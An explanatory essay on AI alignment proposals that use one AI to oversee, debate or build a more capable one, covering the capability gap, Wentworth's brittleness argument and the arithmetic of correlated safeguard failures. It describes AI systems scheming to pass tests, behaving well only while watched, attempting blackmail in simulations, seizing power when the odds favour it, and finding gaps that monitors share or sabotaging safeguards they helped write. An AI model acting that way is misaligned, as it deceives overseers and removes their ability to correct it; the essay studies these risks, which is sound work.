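# Can alignment proposals that rely on controlling far more capable AI be trusted?

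## What does it mean to rely on controlling a more capable system?

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it is doing. Users do much of the everyday checking of today's chatbots. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) describes how a user types an instruction, reads the answer, and asks again if the answer is poor. This works as long as the user can tell a poor answer from a good one.

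Many researchers expect that ability to fail with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. No such system exists, though several companies are trying to build one. In the introduction to his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the gap between superintelligent agents and humans to the gap between adults and children, "except much more so".

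The capability gap is the difference in ability between a system and its overseer, the human or AI that checks its behaviour or work. Singh explains that if the gap grows wide enough, the people in charge may be unable to fully evaluate the system's reasoning, judge whether its actions are safe, or notice when it departs from what they meant. The gap can matter even if it isn't wide in every area. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that an AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses *enough* human capabilities, and that each further one makes it harder to say how capable the system is (quoted by CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). So overseers may also misjudge the size of the gap, which complicates any plan that requires them to stop relying on their own checks at the right moment.

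Broadly, "control" means keeping a system within set limits or under direction, whatever its motives. People use the word in this sense when they ask whether anyone can control a superintelligence. The research programme called "AI control" has a narrower focus on how developers could safely use AI systems that may be deliberately working against their overseers.

### The eight-year-old employer

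Ajeya Cotra (2021) illustrated the capability gap with a story about hiring in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, which Holden Karnofsky retold in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on his blog Cold Takes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the fortune and act as a parent, including choosing a school and deciding when to see the dentist. With no résumés or references, the child can judge applicants only through an interview or work trial that the child designs. Many people apply because there is so much money involved.

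Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now, even if it does harm later. Still others are schemers, who want the wealth and power for themselves.

Suppose the child asks the saint, the sycophant and the schemer each for a business plan. The saint's plan may be sound but dull, or too hard for an eight-year-old to follow, while the sycophant's plan is delightful. A competent schemer works out which plan will win the job and presents that one. If the child has heard that honest people admit their faults, the schemer will admit to a few. A harder interview doesn't obviously help, because the child still has to write the questions and judge the answers.

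For an AI developer, the interview is the set of tests run before release. Karnofsky gives four reasons why a clean result might mislead. He names one after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who looked unusually clean during his sport's crackdown on drugs while running a sophisticated operation to hide his own use. An AI that only appears to behave well can likewise look identical, from outside, to one that does. Karnofsky names another reason after King Lear, who had to judge his daughters while he still held the throne. An AI that behaves while humans are in charge may not continue to do so once it could take over, and nobody can test this cleanly because a real test would have to give it that chance. Karnofsky also worried that AI systems were still too weak to show the deception researchers wanted to study, which made the work like testing medicines only on lab mice. Finally, even if everything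 went well with systems of roughly human ability, systems far beyond it would still be new to everyone, and he likens preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

The lab-mice worry is somewhat weaker now that researchers have examples of misbehavior to study. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since found frontier models covertly changing code, assisting fraud and attempting blackmail in controlled simulations, as Eastern Eye (2026) reported in *Why are companies unable to do anything*. The King Lear problem remains, because a simulation that gives a model no real power doesn't show what would happen if the power were real.

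The story leaves out some advantages that developers have. They make the candidate instead of picking one from a queue, they can repeat the interview as often as they like, and they may learn to read the candidate's mind. Karnofsky calls this "digital neuroscience", and he put the chance of a basic version (enough to spot deception or a strange goal) at around 50/50 if transformative AI was less than a decade away. But the story is too optimistic in guaranteeing that there are saints in the queue, since nobody knows whether current training methods produce any.

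### Limiting what a system can do, shaping what it wants

If developers can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy, they can still try to limit the harm it could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of safety methods in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Capability control methods restrict what an AI can do, and motivation selection methods influence what it wants to do (as worded in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method*). John Danaher noted in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Bostrom was clear that developers would have to put their methods in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might hold a decisive advantage over everyone else.

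Carlsmith's more recent terms are option control and motivation control. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith explains that an AI's options come from its capabilities and its environment. A developer can therefore change them by building the system without a particular ability, tightening security around it, or making cooperation more rewarding. The AI's motivations are whatever it uses to rank those options, and the argument doesn't require them to resemble human feelings.

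Safety depends on how the two combine. In Carlsmith's second essay, on when to worry about AI power-seeking, a system "goes rogue" (seeks power in ways its developers did not intend) when its best rogue option beats its best alternative by its own standards. He gives the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she values the stolen money at 100, a failed attempt at minus 500, and carrying on honestly at 10. At even odds of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 500 = −200 to her, so she doesn't try it. The theft becomes worth more to her than honesty once her chance of success passes 85%, and at 99% it is worth 94.

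Her employer can lower her chance of success with better auditing, or make honest work worth more by giving her a raise. Both are option control. If she had grown up with a strong dislike of breaking into things, worth minus 90 to her, the theft would be worth only 4 even with a 99% chance of success, and she would stay honest. Instilling that dislike is motivation control. People use both to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks the debate about AI has focused too much on the extremes of requiring safety however bad the AI's motives are, or requiring an AI that can be trusted with any amount of power, a standard hardly any human would meet.

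If the capability gap widens while the employee's motives stay the same, her chance of success approaches certainty, so the consequences of failure stop affecting her decision. Her scruples also restrain her less, because a very able thief has many ways to get the money and can look for one that her scruples don't rule out. Her decision then depends only on whether she would rather have the money than not.

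This is roughly how Carlsmith reconstructs the classic argument that a superintelligence would seize power. He points out that the argument depends on a strong assumption, that the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. He finds this "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities advance extremely fast, but far from certain, since somewhat weaker AIs would already exist and people could have used them to strengthen their defences. He acknowledges that his optimism depends on those other AIs, which might team up against humans or might each stop working for the people they are supposed to serve.

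The gap makes both kinds of control harder. For option control, Carlsmith sees the main difficulty as what he calls superhuman strategies, which are routes to power that humans could not have thought of beforehand or cannot recognise while an AI is pursuing them. Developers can limit a superintelligence's abilities only so far before it stops being a superintelligence, so they also have to secure its environment against these strategies, which he expects will itself take superhuman work.

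Motivation control also faces the King Lear problem. Developers can train and test a system in situations where it has no genuine opportunity to go rogue, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where it does, and, in Carlsmith's phrase, "on the first critical try". He concludes that option control holds most promise for systems short of superintelligence, and that anyone building superintelligence will probably need a mature science of motivation control as well. No such science exists yet. He hopes that AI will help to produce it, which raises the eight-year-old's problem again, because people would be relying on capable AI to help them judge capable AI.

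### Where the proposals ask for trust

Four proposals for managing the capability gap come up repeatedly in the debate, and each includes a step where someone has to trust what they cannot check.

Developers who use layered safeguards combine several imperfect protections, such as safety training, monitoring and restricted access, so that one may catch what another misses. They have to trust that no single cause will defeat several layers at once, and they cannot fully test this because the system may find ways around the safeguards that they never thought of.

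Nested oversight is a chain of overseers in which humans check an AI only a little stronger than they are, that AI checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Beyond the first links, the humans have to rely on an AI's assessment of systems they could not assess themselves.

In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, who decides which has the better case. The judge has to trust that the debaters will point out any decisive flaw, and that a false answer is not easier to defend than a true one.

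In automated alignment research, AI would do most of the work of aligning future systems. At some point people would have to act on results they could not have produced and may be unable to evaluate.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth regards plans of this kind as brittle, and his objection is more pressing in the autumn of 2026 because they are no longer far off. Anthropic says that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, a figure cited by a critic of the company in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company also uses AI to automate some of its alignment research, according to Eastern Eye. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's Alignment Science Lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as CBS News reported. He said that the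 company was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve the problem. AI agents under test had broken into other companies' systems that year, but Hubinger called the risk from present models low in a follow-up that Hindustan Times quoted in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He said that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Ten months earlier, Hubinger (2025) had taken much the same line in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judging most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remaining very worried about later ones. At OpenAI, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. One approach he suggests, according to Singh, is to build automated AI researchers that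 work on alignment, with humans kept in the loop.

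## Why are such plans said to be brittle?

The objection comes from *Godzilla Strategies* (Wentworth, 2022), a short forum post criticising plans that use one AI to oversee another, set two AIs to debate each other, or have a partly aligned AI help design the next one. Wentworth thinks these plans are brittle, meaning that they fail completely when any one part goes wrong, with no way to recover. Several commenters complained that the post relied on intuition more than argument, but it does contain an argument, presented through a joke about monsters.

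### The joke

The joke is from *The Slow Winter*, a comic essay about computer hardware that Mickens (2013) wrote while a researcher at Microsoft. It follows a chip designer whose career depends on making transistors smaller. When they become so small that they switch at random and leak voltage, he finds papers suggesting that software could detect the faulty calculations and run them again. Mickens objects that software barely works even on sound hardware. He compares the plan to "asking Godzilla to prevent Mega-Godzilla from terrorizing Japan", which he says does not lead to rising property values in Tokyo. He thinks it would be better to avoid the problem by no longer shrinking transistors.

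In Wentworth's version both monsters are AIs, and he uses the line about property values to answer any clever scheme for managing them. Commenters under the post called the joke unfair to engineers, since software routinely corrects hardware faults. Wentworth answered that engineers have a very solid theory of those errors and that nobody has one for AI.

### The argument in four steps

Without the monsters, the argument goes roughly like this:

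1. A plan for managing a far more capable AI will run into problems that nobody foresaw.
2. The overseers will not notice these problems by themselves, because that inability is why they used AI to help them.
3. People can't put right an error that they don't notice, so errors in such a plan are not recoverable.
4. Therefore, fixing every known way for the plan to fail does not make it safe.

Wentworth is very confident that something will go wrong, but says he doesn't know what. He concludes by warning about alignment researchers' habit of discussing specific failures. For example, the overseeing AI might turn out much weaker than the one it oversees. The two might reach an "acausal agreement", in which they cooperate without communicating because each can predict the other. Or their rivalry might settle into a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither gains by changing its behaviour alone)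 that is bad for humans. Wentworth thinks such lists are useful for guiding research, but worries that people who have dealt with every item will believe the plan now works.

These steps leave a gap, because an unnoticed error need not be a disaster. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries that went undetected for nine years but mattered only for very large lists. For an unnoticed error to ruin the plan, Wentworth also needs errors in these plans to be grave, which he simply includes in his meaning of "brittle" in the original post.

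Wentworth gives more of a reason in a follow-up from the same summer, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently while the executive sees an improvement. Wentworth raises the objection that real organisations do this constantly and humanity is still here. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the human species with only 20th-century capabilities.

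According to this argument, the capability gap makes such plans brittle because it hides errors from the overseers and makes the consequences of an error larger. The argument is therefore strongest against plans for superintelligence, and much weaker against plans for a system whose worst mistake people would survive and could study afterwards.

### Why nobody would catch the error

Wentworth gives a separate reason for each kind of plan. For example, if a company has one AI monitor another for signs of sabotage, Wentworth argues that the staff will miss whatever the monitor misses, because they would not have needed a monitor if they could see such problems themselves.

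Whether Wentworth's point holds depends on why staff needed the monitor. If the other AI writes more than they have time to read, they can still check a sample and discover that the monitor is missing things. The point holds when they could read every word and still not recognise the sabotage. A commenter also distinguished an AI that "goes wrong" by killing everyone from one that starts to act dangerously but is shut off in time. People can recover and learn from the second case, provided something in the plan besides the failed monitor raises the alarm.

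In a debate, the judge never hears about a flaw that both AIs miss or that neither mentions. The follow-up adds that the judge may be no better off when one of them does mention it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches his enemy pour water through a heap of dung and later mix in coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets his enemy see from afar and find holes in the lord's defences. However long they argue, the lord lacks the background knowledge to tell which is right. He could try making the powder himself, but he would be producing explosives on his own land by a procedure he doesn't understand, on the word of an adviser who may not be friendly.

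The gunpowder story strengthens the objection to debate, because in it the error survives even after someone has pointed it out. But the case is extreme, and a judge who shares more knowledge with the debaters might be able to follow the dispute down to a point he can check.

Wentworth argues that plans in which one AI builds the next are brittle because developers who had a better way to detect misalignment in the new system would already have used it on the old one. This is his weakest reason. A commenter on his post pointed out that the parent AI might be aligned but not very competent, while the child is more competent and misaligned. The parent would then pass a test that the child fails, so the developers would catch the problem with a test they already had. However, the test might not work on the child, which may be good enough at deceiving the developers to pass it.

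### The mayor who can't find the flaw

Suppose you are the mayor of Tokyo, and your researchers propose to summon Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. They explain at length how their safeguards will protect the city, and you can't think of a problem they haven't addressed. Wentworth thinks that you obviously shouldn't conclude that Tokyo would survive the plan, and that you would be right to refuse it even if you couldn't explain why.

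Most people would probably side with the mayor. But stubborn people also refuse plans without naming anything wrong with them, so the mayor needs a better reason than a bad feeling.

One reason is that the mayor's failure to find a flaw may be weak evidence that the plan works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the mayor gives plans of this kind a 10% chance of working before hearing any details, and would overlook a fatal flaw nine times out of ten. Finding no flaw then raises the estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%. If the mayor would overlook a fatal flaw only one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 53%, and if only one time in a hundred, to about 92%.

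If the mayor could never spot a fatal flaw, the figure would stay at 10% however good the presentation was. Scott Alexander describes this situation in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, with the example of someone who has a persuasive new theory about the Early Bronze Age. If false arguments sound as convincing to a listener as true ones, being convinced by an argument is no evidence for it, and the listener should keep his original view. Overseers far less capable than the AI they oversee could be in the same position whenever that AI, or another like it, explains why a plan is safe.

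The stakes give the mayor another reason for doubt. Ord and colleagues point out that a report's estimate of the risk of a disaster depends on its reasoning being sound. If *r* is the reported risk, *s* the chance that the reasoning is sound, and *u* the risk if it isn't, the overall risk is *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*. In their example, *r* is one in a billion, while the chance of a flaw (1 − *s*) and the risk given a flaw (*u*) are each one in a thousand. The overall risk is then slightly more than one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

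For the mayor, *u* is far higher than one in a thousand, because if the researchers are wrong about the safeguards, there is a good chance that Tokyo is lost. If *u* is one half, even a 1% chance of a flaw in their reasoning leaves a 0.5% risk of losing the city, however small the risk they calculated. And 1% is not a harsh estimate. Ord's team cite a statistical model in which between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

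The mayor can also ask the researchers to carry the burden of proof. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet the higher standard.

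Taken too far, this reasoning would prevent anyone from approving anything, because any argument might contain a hidden flaw and anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument for safety reduces the chance that every argument is flawed, and that people can accept the remaining chance once it is small enough for the stakes. Price replies that the decision has to depend on the expertise of whoever is raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are not tiny.

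Price's own example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. The example only partly supports the mayor, because one of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, worked for the company that supplied the shuttle's rubber seals and could say which part would fail and why. The mayor doesn't know of any such part, and has only a low opinion of plans like this one and good reason to doubt that a personal inspection would reveal the flaw.

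A low opinion of such a plan is enough to justify refusing to trust it if the opinion is well founded and failure would be irreversible. The refusal becomes unreasonable when no possible evidence would change it. Passing a test that an unsafe plan would probably fail could change it, and so could an independent way of checking that the plan is safe.

In the comments on the post, Wentworth says that dealing with Godzilla would begin to look viable given detailed knowledge of the monster's internals and psychology, including what puts it to sleep, how to steer it, and when tests on small lizards carry over to it. That knowledge would provide fallback options and chances to recover from mistakes. A reader objected that the post had told people to dismiss clever schemes, but Wentworth was now accepting a scheme if it was clever in the right way. Wentworth replied that the key distinction is between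 clever methods for controlling something you understand and clever methods for controlling something you don't. He said the post left this out because it was short.

### Is the comparison fair?

People think poorly of plans that rely on Godzilla because of the films, but there is no equivalent record of people using one superintelligence to restrain another. One commenter called the label "loaded language" and asked whether we should also refrain from summoning Batman in case we get Godzilla by mistake. The same commenter pointed out that people have a say in how an AI is designed, and expected the AIs used for debate or research to be narrow systems that only predict the next piece of text. That expectation looks wrong now that companies run language models as agents, but developers still choose how to train an AI and what to give it access to. Another commenter wrote that the serious proposals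 begin with an ordinary policeman and work up from there.

I think the complaint about the name is correct, because calling both AIs monsters assumes that nobody can make a trustworthy one, which is what the two sides disagree about. But the four steps don't depend on that assumption. They apply as much to a well-meaning overseer that makes mistakes as to a treacherous one, as long as the humans can't tell when it is wrong.

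A different commenter thought the argument would count against any solution. A critic could keep telling someone building a safe aeroplane that it will fall from the sky if anything goes wrong. The critic would be right, but people still fly safely every day.

The argument doesn't apply to aeroplanes because people notice when they crash, investigators can look for the cause, and engineers can change the next design. Wentworth calls this the iterative design loop, and he grants in a follow-up that humanity probably survives if alignment works the same way. Price estimates that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from an AI that threatens the species. But aviation became that safe partly because people learned from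 accidents, which would be impossible after one that killed everyone.

The commenter still has a point about AI, because if people can't notice or reverse a superintelligence's errors, a plan to build one is brittle whether or not a second AI oversees it. Wentworth agrees that plans can be brittle in other ways and calls Godzilla strategies one class that is particularly easy to recognise. People therefore can't judge which way of building a superintelligence is best from brittleness alone. They would have to compare how likely each plan is to fail and how much of the failure they could repair.

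People still disagree about how far the design loop applies. More recently, Wentworth has used his 2022 follow-up to argue against a proposal for making AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), by the person who made the proposal, asks whether developers could start with a somewhat powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully iterate towards full corrigibility. Even this author expects an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence would probably fail.

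### Isn't some overseer better than none?

Wentworth predicted that readers would ask why Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla isn't better than Mega-Godzilla rampaging unchallenged. He answered, "Because Tokyo still gets destroyed." He explained that researchers picture the fight going as they designed it, when they should judge the plan by what would really happen after something went wrong and the monsters were loose in the city.

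A commenter on the post replied that this considers only the worst case. If the chance of disaster is 30% without an overseer and 20% with one, the overseer is worth having, even though the disaster is just as bad when it happens. This seems right to me. Wentworth's answer settles the matter only if failure is nearly certain with or without the overseer, which he mostly asserts rather than shows.

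Another commenter proposed limiting Godzilla, the overseeing AI, to a single output, a signal that either shuts the other AI down or doesn't. The commenter compared this to cutting off Godzilla's limbs and tying him to Mega-Godzilla with his jaws around the other's neck, so that he can only bite. The commenter reasoned that if the overseer failed to act, people would be no worse off than without it, while a shutdown might let them work out what went wrong with the other AI. The commenter conceded that repeated shutdowns might teach later systems to avoid detection, and that people might overestimate the protection and take more risks.

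That last concession matters because greater risk-taking can cancel an overseer's benefit. Suppose a developer would refuse to run a system with more than a 10% chance of causing a disaster, then gets an overseer that stops half of all disasters. If the developer now runs a system that would have a 20% chance without the overseer, the risk is still 10%. If the developer overestimates the overseer and runs one that would have a 30% chance, the risk rises to 15%. Wentworth makes the related point in the comments that adding safeguards reduces the chance of failure only when the safeguards themselves don't increase it.

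The value of an overseer depends on what people would do without one. One reader asked how useful the quip about property values is if the more powerful AI is coming anyway, and in that case even a mediocre overseer seems worth having. But if people build the more powerful AI only because they trust the overseer to restrain it, they should compare the plan with building neither the AI nor its overseer.

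### What Wentworth doesn't object to

Wentworth limits his claim in ways that narrow some of these disputes. He told a commenter that he mostly objects to strategies in which one AI saving us from another is "the primary mechanism of alignment". His more careful claim is that such plans are brittle by default, and that something else in the plan has to solve the hard part of alignment. Someone who had already solved that part could probably add an AI overseer and have a viable plan.

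Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, is his example of something that could solve the hard part of the problem. With good enough tools, he thinks, people could make a plan with an AI overseer work, or at least see in advance that it would fail. But they could do nearly as much with the same tools and no overseer. The tools would raise the plan's chance of success from almost zero to almost certain, while the overseer would add little and might do harm by making the system more complex. He doesn't expect the same benefit from an opaque AI trained to explain another opaque AI, because people would have no built-in way to notice wrong explanations and the original problem would return.

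Wentworth also exempts AI that serves as a research assistant. He says that plan has other problems, but the usual brittleness mostly doesn't apply because there is a human in the loop. Another example in his follow-up gives a reason to be cautious about this exemption. He imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The design works, and he shares it online. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have told him if he had asked, but nothing in his request prompts it to mention the risk. There was a human in the loop here too, so the exemption can only cover research where the human knows enough to ask the right question.

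## Can many imperfect safeguards add up to reliable control?

The commenters who called Wentworth's joke unfair to engineers made the wider point that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

Computer memory is one example. A stored bit sometimes flips from 0 to 1 or back. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of being wrong when the computer reads it. If the computer keeps three copies of every bit and goes with the majority, it makes a mistake only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Real memory uses codes that take up much less extra space. One commenter described a code common in company servers that corrects one wrong bit and detects two, and said that machines at their own company restart when they detect two. Engineers have become so good at correcting errors that each new generation of storage uses parts with higher error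 rates than the last.

Another commenter pointed out that safety engineers also routinely have one computer watch another. They work out how each part could fail, then add spare parts that either keep the system running or bring it to a safe stop. The commenter argued that replacing "AI" with "computer" in Wentworth's argument shows that it is wrong. Wentworth expects something to go wrong that nobody foresaw, but a well-designed system can survive the failure of any single part, even if the part fails in some ways its designers never imagined.

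### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

AI researchers call combining several imperfect safeguards defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, and explains that the success of this approach depends on how much the techniques' failures overlap. If every technique failed under exactly the same conditions, adding more of them would provide no extra protection.

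Suppose a developer has four safeguards that each miss 1 dangerous case in 10. If their misses are independent, all four miss the same case only 1 time in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of dangerous cases involve what engineers call a common-cause failure, where a single cause defeats all four safeguards at once, they fail together about 500 times as often.

The general formula for the chance that every safeguard fails is

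c + (1 − c)p^k

where *c* is the chance that a shared cause defeats them all, *p* is the chance that any one safeguard misses a case when that cause is absent, and *k* is the number of safeguards. With the numbers above, this gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.050095.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
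| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

The second safeguard is still worth having because it cuts the risk by more than half. After that, extra safeguards barely reduce the risk, and no number of them can bring it below 5%. To get below 5%, a developer has to find and remove the shared cause of failure, or add a safeguard that it doesn't affect.

### Why AIs might fail together

The simplest shared cause of failure is that the safeguards are copies of one model. Copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, so an input that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The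 update came from a security company, so the safeguard itself was the shared cause.

Using different models helps only if they have different weaknesses, but companies train their models on much of the same text. Even safeguards designed to work differently can turn out to be alike. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to complement training it to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two have functionally similar effects, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025).

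When a commenter suggested using hundreds or thousands of weak AI monitors, each catching only a small fraction of problems, Wentworth replied that their failures would be highly correlated even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. The monitors would all have learned from the system's earlier reasoning. If the system began to reason differently, for example by planning around the consequences of its actions, that reasoning would be unfamiliar to all of them at once.

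The AI may also search for gaps in the safeguards. A different commenter used this to distinguish safety engineering, which deals mostly with random and independent faults, from security, which deals with intelligent opponents. If a system could cause harm in 10,000 ways, and four safeguards with independent weaknesses covered all but one of them, a random fault would hit the uncovered one about once in 10,000 times. An opponent that knew which one it was would choose it every time. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would predict how often they fail against random faults, but not against such an opponent.

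An AI that doesn't know where the gaps in the safeguards are has to guess, and a wrong guess may get it caught. Layers of safeguards can therefore deter an AI that is no better at finding gaps than the people who tried to close them. They offer much less protection against a far more capable one, which is the case that worries Wentworth.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Researchers have measured how much models' ordinary mistakes overlap, mostly with test questions that have known answers. Two models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them even if their mistakes are independent, so researchers have to allow for chance agreement. Goel and colleagues devised a score that subtracts it. The score is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it rises towards 1 as their answers, including their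 wrong ones, become more alike.

The team applied the score to 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If the trend continues, developers will depend more on AI overseers as errors get harder for humans to spot, while those overseers become more likely to make the same errors.

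Goel's team also asked nine models to mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Better models also tended to resemble the judges, which explains part of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. The researchers couldn't establish that similarity caused the generous marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

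In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

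Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would share more errors than random picking predicts even if their mistakes were otherwise independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are. The study tested all 703 pairs among 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions, and still found more shared errors than chance would produce.

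Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail less alike. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then estimated how much structure two models' responses shared by measuring how much space a program saved when it compressed them together. After they corrected for how often each character appeared, the pairs with the least shared structure had 48% fewer excess shared errors than the pairs with the most. Choosing pairs whose responses differed in meaning had almost no effect. Measuring shared structure may help developers reduce *c*, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, and the researchers haven't tested whether a panel of dissimilar models works better as a safeguard.

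Other researchers have converted the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of the 51 may be mistakes in the answer key, but in about half of the errors, the judges reported a contradiction where the key had none.

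*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones because their errors overlapped. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. A developer who saw all ten judges approve an answer would have only as much evidence as three or four independent judges would provide.

These figures come from unintentional mistakes on test questions, so the formula can't use them as the chance that a dangerous AI gets past its monitors. That chance could be lower if developers combine AI monitors with different kinds of safeguards, or higher if the AI searches for weaknesses. But developers have no good reason to assume that several language models will fail independently.

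### When AI helps to write the safeguards

Software safeguards such as access restrictions and activity logs don't share a language model's blind spots, unless a language model wrote them. Barrett and colleagues raised this concern when they reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It argued in part that a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human to get past the kind of oversight that companies apply to their employees.

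Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind assumed this oversight would work and did not show that its layers were independent of each other. They also describe a circular dependence. If AI helps write the monitoring tools, tests and logs that developers later use to oversee AI, a flaw in one model's work can weaken the checks on its successors. A misaligned model could then attack the oversight from within. In the formula, the model that worked on all the safeguards is the shared cause.

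The reviewers rate the plausibility of this kind of deliberate sabotage as low to moderate, but rising as companies give AI more of the work. Even without bad motives, there is a danger that staff who see an AI do good work for months may check it less and gradually lose their understanding of the systems they are supposed to supervise.

The review found a similar lack of independence in DeepMind's evidence. Eleven tests checked whether the model understood and could exploit its own situation, but nine of them required it to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests.

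They add that in other industries a system that could cause severe harm typically must have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this just by testing a system from the outside. In theory, nine independent safeguards that each miss 1 case in 10 would together miss only one in a billion. But the developer would also have to show that the chance of a shared failure was even smaller.

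The six reviewers set out to break the case and had little contact with DeepMind. DeepMind had already listed several of the weaknesses itself. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research. They also say that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. These caveats don't remove the circularity, which would affect any developer that lets AI write its safeguards without independently checking the work.

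One of the engineers who commented on Wentworth's post suggested a partial solution. An AI could write a safeguard along with a mathematical proof that it works, and a simple human-written program could check the proof. People would then not have to trust the AI, but they would still have to state correctly what the safeguard should do, which is hard when they can't foresee the danger.

### An overseer that can only trigger a shutdown

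The same engineer's overseer can only shut the other AI down, which avoids some of the danger of relying on a capable AI. It can't take harmful actions of its own, and it never gives advice, so it can't talk anyone into a bad plan. If it is treacherous or mistaken, it can only fail to make a necessary shutdown or make an unnecessary one.

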